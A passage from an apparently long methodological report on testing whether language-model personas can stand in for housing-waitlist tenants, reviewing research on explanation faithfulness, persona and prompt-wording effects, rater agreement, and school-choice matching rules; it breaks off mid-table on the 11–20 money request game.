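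Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar case. The observer, which is another language model, makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

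Here A is the proportion of correct predictions. If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, G is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, G ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but they provided less than half of the possible improvement in accuracy. They were more useful than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, gave for the same answers.

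Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Many people would give the same principle as their reason, and a rater who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt it.

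Models can do better when they have to report how much each attribute matters. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices made by 100 imaginary people with randomly generated preferences. One of them, a condo buyer, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed the choices but not the preferences, and because the preferences were random, the model could not report them correctly by guessing what most buyers like. After training, the weights it reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Further training on accurate reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

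A prompt can also make a model's reasons look more human while making them less faithful to how the model decided. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would reverse their own decision. Larger models were better at naming changes that reversed it. One style of prompt that guided the models with rationales produced answers closer to the evidence people pick out but less likely to reverse the decision. Analysts who adjusted a prompt until simulated tenants gave the same reasons as real tenants could therefore know less about why the simulated tenants refuse.

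### People misreport their reasons too

The reasons people give are not fully reliable either. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation, describes a study in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they gave reasons other than its position.

People may defend a view they have just rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate moral statements on paper, then secretly used a slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of them. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

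People seem to report their reasons more accurately for ordinary choices between homes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, then report how much each of nine attributes had mattered. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two versions of the study, and 0.57 in a third version about films. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had considered only the most important one. In the two housing versions, 35% and 36% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

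These correlations are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.54, because Morris and colleagues asked people about their own preferences, while GPT-4o had to report preferences that researchers had given it at random. But the results suggest that tenants' reports of what mattered to them deserve more trust than their accounts of how they reached a decision. If a model and the tenants cite different reasons, the tenants may be the ones misreporting, so the analysts need to test both sets of reasons.

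### A procedure for coding the reasons

The analysts should first collect reasons from tenants and from the model, using the same question and word limit. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before deciding, and more to outcomes when they explained a decision afterwards. So if tenants explain their choices afterwards, the model should too.

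Asking a model for reasons may affect its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can make a model perform worse, and that explanations vary between runs. The analysts should therefore run each persona several times and check that the model accepts about as many flats when they don't ask for reasons as when they do.

Next, they mix the two sets of rationales and hide where each came from. They should remove obvious giveaways, such as a remark about being a language model, without rewriting the rest. Hall and colleagues similarly deleted the experimenters' words and any explicit mention of the direction of the rating before three raters judged which view each participant had argued for. After coding, the raters can guess the source of each rationale. If they are usually right, hiding the source has not worked.

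The raters also need a list of considerations, each with a definition. Samway and colleagues offer a list of 16, including saving the most lives, protecting the vulnerable and choosing at random. They drew it up from about 100 model responses, so it could omit reasons that only people give. A list for the waitlist should come from a sample of answers from both tenants and models. It should separate reasons that sound alike, such as refusing because a better flat may come up and refusing because this one is unbearable.

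Two raters then work independently, marking every consideration that each rationale cites. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when a consideration is rare. Suppose each rater finds a mention of noise in 5 of 100 rationales, but they agree on only one of the five. They also agree that 91 rationales do not mention noise, so their raw agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

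κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, which makes κ about 0.16. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0, so these raters need a clearer definition of noise. The analysts should report κ for each consideration and explain how the raters resolved their disagreements.

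If there are thousands of rationales, a language model can do some of the coding. Samway and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked a sample against manual coding. Gemini found 86% of the considerations in the manual coding, and 85% of those it reported were correct. That check covered only text written by models, so the city would have to test the coder on tenants' writing before using it. If the coder missed more of the tenants' reasons than of the model's, the error would look like a difference between tenants and the model standing in for them.

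Once the rationales are coded, the analysts can compare the share of tenants who cite each consideration with the share of runs that do, in the same way they compare choices. They then change a cited consideration to find out whether it affects those choices. Suppose many rationales mention a 50-minute commute, and 30% of both tenants and runs refuse the flat. The analysts offer the same flat with a 20-minute commute. If refusals fall to 18% among tenants but only to 28% among runs, the model's remarks about commuting are little evidence of what drives its choices. Each tenant should see only one version, chosen at random. The analysts should also change something nobody cites, such as the order of the flats on the page, because uncited details can affect choices too, as position did for the stocking shoppers, who never mentioned it.

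A small effect does not always mean the stated reason was false. A tenant may have a threshold, like the interviewees who ignored short waits, and cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 45 might not cross it. A flat that is both damp and far from work gives a tenant two sufficient reasons to refuse, so fixing either problem alone may change nothing. The analysts can check for this by also offering the flat with both problems fixed.

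## Testing the effect of the prompt and the persona

Tenants on a simulated waitlist need to differ from one another, and most of those differences have to come from the personas. If 85% of real tenants in damp flats accept an offer and 60% of those in tolerable flats do, the acceptance rates of the matching personas should also differ by about 25 percentage points.

A persona can fail by having no effect, so that the model makes the same choices whether or not the tenant's walls are damp. It can also produce a stereotype, as when pensioners refuse slightly more often than younger applicants but the model has every pensioner refuse. Or it may determine the answer in advance. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to divide $100 as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". This makes sense in a study of how models produce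 generous and selfish answers, but a city that described a tenant as picky would learn little from the tenant's refusals.

### Random personas in a dictator game

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested which parts of a persona change a model's choices. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, each played 10,000 dictator games. Both players began with the same sum, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100. The dictator could give away any part of the extra money and, in one of the two versions of the game, could also take money from the other player.

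For each game, Ma randomly assembled a persona from traits such as age, gender, education, income and occupation, using answer options from two large US surveys. Each persona also had one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In a parallel set of games, the models predicted what a person with these traits would do, rather than playing as that person, and the results were similar.

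To compare the models with people, Ma reviewed earlier experiments to find out whether each factor tends to make people more or less generous. Ma then checked whether the factor had a statistically significant effect in the same direction on each model. The preprint (Ma, 2024) lists the results for each factor.

| Factor | Models that matched the human direction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Dictator will meet the stranger afterwards | 8 |
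| Dictator can take money | 7 |
| Other player is a friend | 6 |
| Education | 6 |
| Size of the extra amount | 5 |
| Gender | 4 |
| Marital status | 1 |
| Age | 0 |

For each of the four personality dimensions, five or six models matched the direction of the human effect. Overall, the models matched the human direction more reliably when the situation changed than when the persona's demographic traits changed. If this carries over to housing, a model could respond sensibly to a new waitlist rule and still be wrong about which tenants refuse.

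Llama-3.1-405B matched people best, on 10 of the 12 factors whose effect on human giving has an expected direction. GPT-4o matched them on only two, both about the situation. None of the five demographic traits or four personality dimensions in the results significantly affected GPT-4o's giving, even though it played more than 9,500 usable games. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias may have made models less likely to reproduce real differences between groups.

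These matches are only in the direction of the effect. If women give slightly more than men, a model whose simulated women give 30 percentage points more still counts as a match. With thousands of games per model, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. Some of the failures to match may be due to small samples, because Ma kept only games in which the model calculated the payoffs correctly. That left 96% of the games for Llama-3.1-70B but only 5% for the smallest Qwen model, which makes an effect harder to detect in the Qwen model.

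Ma compared the spread of giving with human figures. In a large review of dictator games, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, with the rest in between. The models mostly gave nothing or half. The comparison is rough because the games had different rules and a random mix of traits doesn't produce a realistic population. But if varied personas made models behave like varied people, we would expect more of the models' choices to fall in between.

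### Identity against payoffs

A persona can also make a model less responsive to the rules, which is a more serious problem for a policy simulation. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) studies this with a four-player climate game in which an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens each choose between a green action and an alternative that saves money or effort. For example, the industrialist can produce cleanly or pollute, and the activist can campaign or stay quiet.

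The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with a table of payoffs. In 41 of them, everyone choosing green is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by switching alone. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for nobody to choose green. In a debt crisis, for instance, the industrialist scores at least 9.5 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

Two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B played every scenario five times in each condition, with and without personas and with the payoffs visible or hidden. The activist's persona began "You coordinate civil society pressure for ambitious climate action." The industrialist's described someone who prefers profitability but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. With the payoffs visible, the games ended in an equilibrium this often:

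| | Polluting scenarios, with personas | Polluting scenarios, without | Green scenarios, with personas | Green scenarios, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that identity overrides incentives. The Qwen models' results in the polluting scenarios support this, but in the green scenarios all four models reached the green equilibrium less often without personas, and Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell from 75% to 17%. If removing the personas had simply made the models follow the payoffs, these rates should not have fallen. Perhaps the prompt without personas made Qwen2.5-32B more inclined to choose the selfish-looking action regardless of the payoffs.

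The two prompts differed in more than identity. The prompt without personas called the model a player in a strategic game and told it to choose based on the payoff information. This instruction could have caused some of the change. A fairer comparison would include it in both prompts or in neither.

The zeros also overstate how often individual players went against their payoffs. The polluting equilibrium occurs only if all four players make the choices that produce it, so a single activist who campaigns prevents it. If each player independently followed the payoffs 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of games (0.8⁴). In one example in the paper, Qwen2.5-7B played the industrialist with the payoffs in view and chose to pollute.

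The study had no human comparison, so it can't show which prompt produces more realistic behaviour. Real activists do sometimes campaign even when it harms their own interests. But personas could mislead the city. If a persona describes a tenant as desperate to move, the model may accept every offer, with or without a penalty for refusing. The simulation would then show that the penalty has no effect on this tenant, but only because the persona had already determined the model's choice.

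Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the personas. One gave only the role's name, one used crude stereotypes, and one instructed the model to maximise its payoff and use the persona only for style. Across the seven versions, the same scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model. This variation can't all be attributed to wording, because some versions also changed the meaning, and the researchers don't report how many different outcomes come from repeating a single version.

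### Real and simulated partisans

Some personas produce differences much closer to those among people. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated US Democrats and Republicans who shared money with a supporter of their own party or the other one, and compared the party gap with earlier human studies. The party gap is how much more people give to their own side. In a $10 dictator game, the gap among people was $0.67 in a 2014 study and $2.40 in a 2019 one.

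The researchers used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as helpful assistants. They described each person in four ways: questions and answers about demographic traits, a short first-person biography, a short second-person biography, and a long life story. They generated the life stories by having a base model answer interview questions about topics such as childhood, turning points and neighbourhood. They then matched each real participant with the simulated person whose demographic traits were closest.

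The life stories worked best overall. In the 2019 dictator game, they produced average party gaps of $2.23 to $2.50 across three models, close to the human gap of $2.40. The shorter descriptions produced gaps of $1.53 to $2.01.

In the simulation of the 2014 study, the other player's party had about the right effect on giving, but the amounts were too high. Simulated Republicans gave $3.95 to fellow Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats, while real ones gave $3.21 and $2.56. This kind of error might be tolerable when estimating only how a rule changes acceptance, but not when predicting how many flats people will refuse.

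The close agreement also depended on two additions by Moon and colleagues, who told the model what year it was and filtered out implausible or inconsistent answers. With the life stories but neither addition, one model's party gap for 2014 was $0.33. Adding the year alone reduced it to $0.14, filtering alone raised it to $0.41, and using both raised it to $0.72. The researchers compared these versions against the same human results they wanted to reproduce, so the best version might do less well on a new study.

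Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to ask why the party gap had grown so much between 2014 and 2019. The human studies from those years also differed in their instructions and participants. The later instructions repeated the other player's party in capital letters just before the answer. In the simulation, switching to the later instructions widened the gap by $1.18 on average, while changing the year widened it by $0.40 and changing the participants made almost no difference. In a trust game, the instructions again mattered more than the year.

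This suggests that the wording of the studies may explain more of the growth than rising partisanship does. Confirming this prediction would require giving both sets of instructions to real participants in the same year. Sensitivity to wording isn't always a fault in a stand-in, because if capital letters make real partisans less generous to the other side, they should have the same effect on a model that represents those partisans accurately.

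### Ballots, option order and stated interests

The earlier study *LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), tested the effect of the format of a public spending decision as well as the persona. It used votes that 180 university students in Zurich had cast on 24 city projects in an experiment on allocating 60,000 Swiss francs. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B each cast 180 votes under the same rules.

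When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved a median of 10, compared with 5 for GPT-4 and 7 for LLaMA-2. Yang and colleagues also had both models choose exactly five projects, rank five, or divide ten points among the projects. They compared the resulting rankings of all 24 projects using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average τ across ballot formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2, so changing the ballot affected the models' collective choice more than the students'.

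The order of the list also affected the models' votes. Reversing it changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that τ between the old and new rankings was −0.2. Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing only the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The models gave convincing explanations for their votes in every version, so reading individual answers would not have revealed the problem. The students saw only one order, so the study can't show whether their votes would have been more consistent.

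Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling ones. Yang and colleagues suspect it was relying on a stereotype of university students, since the prompt had described the voter as one. They then built a persona for each student from survey answers about their district, preferred types of project and concern about cost.

To compare individual votes, they divided the number of projects that both the student and the model chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two voters who pick five projects each and agree on two score 2/8, or 0.25. Personas raised GPT-4's average from 0.18 to 0.30 and LLaMA-2's from 0.14 to 0.21. Picking five projects at random would score about 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without a persona was barely better than chance. Personas also brought GPT-4's overall ranking closer to the students', raising τ from 0.39 to 0.54.

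But GPT-4 took the personas too literally. The students typically gave a little under half of their votes to projects in their own district, and a similar share to projects in their preferred category. When GPT-4 played the students, it gave these projects a larger share. Similarly, a simulated tenant whose persona mentions liking balconies could turn down every flat without one, even though the real tenant would happily give up a balcony for a lower rent.

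No one seems to have repeated this vote with newer models, but later work has compared personas across a wider range of tasks. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, reconstructed 12 human experiments and ran them on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. They gave each model no persona, an instruction to act as a human participant, a demographic persona, or a full backstory. One of their scores estimates how likely the model and the human study are to agree on whether an effect exists and on its direction.

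Averaged over the ten models, the score was 0.46 without a persona, 0.44 with the instruction to act human, 0.48 with demographics and 0.47 with a backstory. Four models scored highest with a backstory, four with demographics and two without a persona. A backstory raised Gemini's score on individual judgements from 0.50 to 0.67 but reduced its score on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. Agreement on the size of effects was poor throughout, with a best result of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

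The type of question may explain some of these mixed results. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) summarises earlier research in which personas had little effect on how models labelled texts but a sizeable effect on how they answered surveys about themselves. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that personas help most on questions where people disagree, because on other questions the model's default answer may already be the common one. If so, personas should be more useful for simulating a borderline offer than one that almost every tenant would accept. However, personas don't always make models behave like people, and several prompting methods failed to do so in the money request game, which the next section covers.

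### Where personas come from

Census tables are a cheap source of personas and cover the whole population, but they leave out most of what makes a tenant refuse a flat. If analysts draw age from one table and household size from another independently, they get the right share of 20-year-olds and of families with four children, but too many 20-year-olds with four children. Ma's random combinations made it easier to isolate the effect of each trait, but a city simulating its own applicants needs combinations that occur in real households.

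A survey can ask applicants directly about rent, commuting and noise, and it keeps each person's answers together. The main danger is asking a question too close to the decision. An applicant who says they would refuse any ground-floor flat has already given the answer the model is supposed to predict. A model may also infer too much from an answer. If a persona mentions that a tenant wants a lift, the model might infer that the tenant is old. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a way to limit this, in which a model turns each survey answer into a sentence about the persona, worded to discourage broader inferences. The wording of these sentences mattered mainly because of this hedging.

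Interviews provide much more detail, in the applicant's own words. Stanford researchers used long interviews to build agents that represent real people. But interviews are expensive, and a housing applicant's account of debt, illness or a violent partner may be too sensitive to send to a commercial model.

A model can also write the profiles, as it did for the life stories in the partisan study. This costs little and allows profiles of any length, but a plausible life story isn't evidence that anyone has lived it. Moon and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and others in which model-written personas seldom mentioned hardship or other negative experiences, and simulations based on them rarely agreed with human results. Moon and colleagues blame the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant and argue that base models are a better source. Leaving out illness, debt and family conflict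 would make profiles of people on a public housing waitlist particularly misleading.

SRAP-Agent combined two of these sources by taking its tenants' incomes from statistics and having a language model invent their tastes. The city could instead survey applicants about their tastes, or fit the personas to choices applicants have already made. The section on correcting a model with human data covers the second method.

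### How much the wording matters

Findings on how much the wording of a persona matters vary widely. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in models' scores on self-report questionnaires, and the design of the prompt for less than 1%. But models that describe themselves consistently across prompts may still vary in the choices they make.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found something close to the opposite in a study of decisions. Two language models rewrote consumer complaints about financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes, and were told to keep every fact. Another model then estimated how likely each complaint was to deserve no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Persona effects that held across both rewriting models accounted for only about 1.6% of the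 variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and random variation.

The 1.6% is a good result in Priest's setting, because a fair decision shouldn't depend on the complainant's style, but it would be a serious failure in a simulation of tenants. Priest's method suits both cases, because crossing every persona with two sets of paraphrases and all six orders of the options makes it possible to estimate how much each contributed.

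Wording can also matter in one version of a task and not in another. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), changing the wording and position of one part of the prompt raised cooperation in a repeated game from 0 of 40 decisions to 37 of 40. In a one-shot game, rewording the prompt changed GPT-4.1's cooperation by less than one percentage point. A waitlist with several offers is more like the repeated game, so a test with a single offer could miss the effect of wording.

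Sometimes the wording of a prompt changes the size of an effect but not its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tests three ways of telling a model that it is a native speaker of a language before it gives personal advice, and compares the results with advice the model wrote in that language. The main differences had the same direction with all three wordings, but their size and statistical significance varied. The size matters as much as the direction to a city that needs to know how many people will refuse a flat.

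### A test plan

The analysts can begin with 50 survey respondents and four kinds of prompt. The first contains the rules and the offer but no information about the tenant. The second adds an irrelevant persona, with details such as a March birthday and a favourite football team. The third adds a demographic persona with the respondent's age, household, income and current rent. The fourth also describes the respondent's flat, commute and tastes, but leaves out any answer that directly reveals the choice. Everything else in the prompts should stay the same, to avoid the problem in the climate game.

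The irrelevant persona shows how much the model's choices vary when it is given any description. If changing the persona's football team shifts the acceptance rate as much as changing its income does, the apparent effect of income means little. The irrelevant and rich personas should be about the same length, so that prompt length doesn't explain a difference between them.

Each prompt needs at least three wordings, each with "accept" and "refuse" in both orders. With 50 personas, three wordings, two orders and ten runs of each combination, each kind of persona requires 3,000 runs. The prompt with no persona can be run 500 times for each of its six combinations of wording and order, which also makes 3,000 runs.

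Rewording the persona and rewording the question are different tests. Real tenants never read a persona, so if two descriptions of the same tenant produce different choices, at least one of those choices is wrong. But tenants read the question, and they may react to its wording or to the order of the options. The analysts should therefore randomly assign tenants different versions of the question and check whether the model's answers change as much as the tenants' answers do.

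The following invented results show how to separate the effect of the persona from the effect of its wording. Each percentage in the three wording columns is the acceptance rate in 200 runs, 100 with each order of the options. The last column gives the rate among real tenants in the same situation.

| Persona | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Model's average | Real tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
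| Lives in a damp flat | 90% | 82% | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Lives with relatives | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Lives in a tolerable flat | 62% | 58% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| Average | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% | 70% |

The model's overall average is 70%. To measure the total variation, the analysts subtract 70 from each of the nine results in the wording columns, square the differences and add them up, which gives 1,096. The persona averages differ from 70 by 12, 0 and −12 points, and each covers three results, so the persona's part is 3 × (12² + 0² + 12²), or 864. The wording averages differ from 70 by 6, 0 and −6 points, so the wording's part is 3 × (6² + 0² + 6²), or 216. The remaining 16 arises because the effect of the wording differs between personas.

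The persona therefore accounts for 79% of the variation, the wording for 20%, and their combination for 1%. With 200 runs per result, chance alone would add about 40 to the combined part on average, so the observed 16 is no evidence that the wordings affect the personas differently. A large combined part would be a concern because it could mean, for instance, that the tenant in the damp flat is the most likely to accept under one wording and the least likely under another.

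The model gets the overall acceptance rate and the order of the three groups right, but it exaggerates the differences between them, as a stereotype would. The gap between tenants in damp and tolerable flats is 24 points in the model, three times the 8 points among real tenants. The 79% alone could therefore mislead an analyst about how well the personas work. Changing the wording of the prompt also moves the model's acceptance rate by 12 points, more than the real gap between the groups.

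If the analysts pick the wording that best matches the survey, they should test it on respondents whose answers they did not use to choose it. They should also run every wording under both the old and the new waitlist rules. A wording that raises acceptance by 6 points under both rules distorts the acceptance rate but not the estimated effect of the new rule. If the new rule raises acceptance by 2 points under one wording and by 15 under another, the simulation doesn't yet give a usable estimate of that effect.

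## Allocation rules that reward strategy

A claimant's best choice often depends on the rules and on other claimants, as well as on what the claimant wants. Suppose a tenant on the city's waitlist is offered a flat worth £300 a month more to them than their present home, and the next offer, in a year, will be worth £400 a month more than their present home. A tenant who needs a flat for the next ten years gains £36,000 by accepting and £43,200 by waiting. A tenant who needs one for only three years gains £10,800 by accepting and £9,600 by waiting. Real tenants don't know when the next offer will come or how good it will be, so many of them will choose wrongly. A model that calculates better than they do will refuse different flats than they would, even if its preferences match theirs exactly.

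Other rules reward people for misreporting their preferences. A parent may get a better nursery place by leaving a popular nursery off the list, but only if they guess correctly what other parents will do. Economists have also designed rules under which no one can gain by misreporting. These rules are a good test of whether a model can stand in for people, because the best answer is known and the tester can compare the model's mistakes with people's.

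### Deferred acceptance with three children

The best known of these rules is deferred acceptance, which many school systems use. Suppose three nurseries have one place each and three children each want a place.

| Child | Parents' true ranking | | Nursery | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | River, Park, Hill | | Park | Ana, Chloe, Ben |
| Ben | Park, River, Hill | | River | Ben, Ana, Chloe |
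| Chloe | Park, River, Hill | | Hill | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

If all the parents rank honestly, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ana applies to River, while Ben and Chloe apply to Park. River provisionally holds its place for Ana. Park holds its place for Chloe, who has priority over Ben there, and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to River, where he has priority over Ana. River now holds its place for Ben and rejects Ana.
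3. Ana applies to Park, where she has priority over Chloe. Park rejects Chloe.
4. Chloe applies to River, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
5. Chloe applies to Hill, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a place, so all three become final.

Applying to Park first didn't reduce Ben's chance at River, even if his parents might have worried that it would. River's place was still provisional when he applied there, and his priority counted as much in the second round as it would have in the first. No parent can get a better place by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other parents submit, but they can get a worse one. If Ben's parents had played safe by listing Hill first, he would have ended up there instead of at River.

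The older Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final immediately. River would already have been full when Ben applied, so he would have gone to Hill. His parents could have got him into River by listing it first. Ranking the schools honestly is a mistake for them, but they can only know that by predicting the other parents' rankings.

*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out that the guarantee under deferred acceptance also requires that families can rank every school without a fee or other burden. If parents could list just two nurseries, Chloe's honest list of Park and River would leave her without a place, but listing Park and Hill would get her one.

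Chloe's application to Park didn't get her a place there, but it set off the chain of rejections that kept Ana and Ben from getting their first choices. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels applications like this one. Ana then gets River, Ben gets Park and Chloe still gets Hill. The drawbacks are that Ben takes a place for which Chloe had priority, and that applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

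Top trading cycles is another alternative, in which each child points to their favourite nursery and each nursery points to the child with the highest priority there. Ana points to River, River to Ben, Ben to Park, and Park back to Ana. This forms a closed loop, so Ana gets River and Ben gets Park, and the procedure repeats with whoever is left. The outcome here is the same as under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but under top trading cycles a child can never get a better place by misreporting their preferences.

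### How parents rank schools

People often misreport their preferences even when it can't help them. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents and 216 students competed in groups of 18 for places at seven imaginary schools. In most versions, participants earned £55 for a place at their top school and £2 for their bottom school. Participants knew their own priority at each school and how many others liked it best.

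Only 26% of the parents submitted their true ranking under deferred acceptance, and 29% did so under the efficiency-adjusted version. No parent gained by misreporting under either rule. Misreporting left 13% of parents with a worse school under deferred acceptance and 27% under the efficiency-adjusted version. Nearly nine in ten parents passed a quiz on the procedure, so most seem to have understood it.

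Students ranked schools truthfully about as often as parents but made different mistakes. Some participants had high enough priority at their favourite school to be guaranteed a place if they listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, 16 of the 48 students in this position listed another school first, compared with 1 of 24 parents. A model could therefore match the parents' rate of truthful ranking and still make the students' errors, or errors nobody makes. Freer and colleagues describe two common patterns: moving a school down because it seems out of reach, and moving a popular school up. A tester can count how often each appears in the model's rankings.

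In earlier experiments, the rate of truthful ranking under deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to more than 90%, depending on the design, so a model can be compared fairly only with people who faced the same market.

### How truthfully models rank

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino came close to such a comparison in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*. They used GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and the prompt described it as a job market, a high school entrance system or a nursery system. The researchers gave the models everyone's preferences and priorities, and ran each combination of model, rule, description and set of preferences 100 times. For deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version, they reused the instructions and some of the preferences from an earlier human experiment by Cerrone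 and colleagues.

| Rule | People ranking truthfully | Models ranking truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in a random order | 40–60% | 99–100% |

Hoshino and colleagues base their comparison with people on the two sets of preferences in the first two rows. The human figures in the last row come from other experiments with different instructions, so the comparison in that row is rougher.

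The models were more honest than people under every rule in the table, but the change between the first two rows matters more for a policy simulation. Switching to the efficiency-adjusted version raised honesty by about 15 percentage points among people and lowered it by 8 among the models. A city that used these models to compare the two rules would get the direction of the effect wrong. The effect on people is uncertain, though, because the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment were about equally honest under both rules.

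The models did not always rank truthfully. Under top trading cycles, Gemini mostly did so between 70% and 90% of the time. This was generally less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though truthful ranking is always safe under top trading cycles and not under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Both models misreported heavily under the Boston mechanism and often got better places when they did. Misreporting often backfired under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, though the preferences and rules were the same.

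The models' written reasoning sometimes included the procedure's name and best strategy, neither of which was in the prompt. The models had probably learned about these procedures, which few parents have read about, from their training text.

Hoshino and colleagues study models as delegates, which make decisions on a person's behalf. The models' 95% honesty under deferred acceptance is useful to a parent who lets one fill in the nursery form, but it makes them less accurate as stand-ins for real parents, who make many more mistakes. The researchers were not trying to make the models imitate those mistakes, so their results don't rule out a prompt that would.

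These mistakes can change which rule looks best. Freer and colleagues took the rankings that parents submitted under the efficiency-adjusted rule, replaced some with the parents' true rankings, and calculated how often the outcome was efficient, meaning that no group could swap places so that someone gained and nobody lost. At the 29% honesty they had observed, 2.6% of outcomes were efficient, compared with 33% at 70% honesty and 72% at 90%. Stand-ins about as honest as Hoshino and colleagues' models could therefore make the rule look efficient in most markets, when its outcomes with these parents almost never were.

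### What the prompt does to honesty

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, older models they chose because they still made mistakes. Each model ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. On average, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, and any untruthful ranking gets at least one of them wrong, so at most about a quarter of the rankings were untruthful.

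Adding a short explanation that a rejection only redirects an application reduced the error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to consider what they would do after a first rejection raised it to 7.8%, and asking what others expected them to do raised it to 9.1%. A risk-averse persona raised it to about 19%, although Freer and colleagues had expected, based on an earlier experiment, that risk aversion would make people more truthful.

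A tester could probably find a prompt that makes a model misreport as often as parents do, but the model could still be a poor stand-in, because it might respond differently than parents would to a change in the rules or in how the city explains them. If a leaflet with the same sentence about rejections nearly eliminated misreporting in a simulation, it would be rash to expect that effect on parents, most of whom misreported even after passing a quiz on the procedure.

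### The money request game

Under the Boston mechanism, a parent's best ranking depends on how other parents rank, and their rankings depend on what they expect. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised the 11–20 money request game to measure how far people follow this kind of reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The table shows what a player receives for some possible requests.

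| Player's request | Other player asks for 20 | Other player asks for 19 | Other player asks for 18 |
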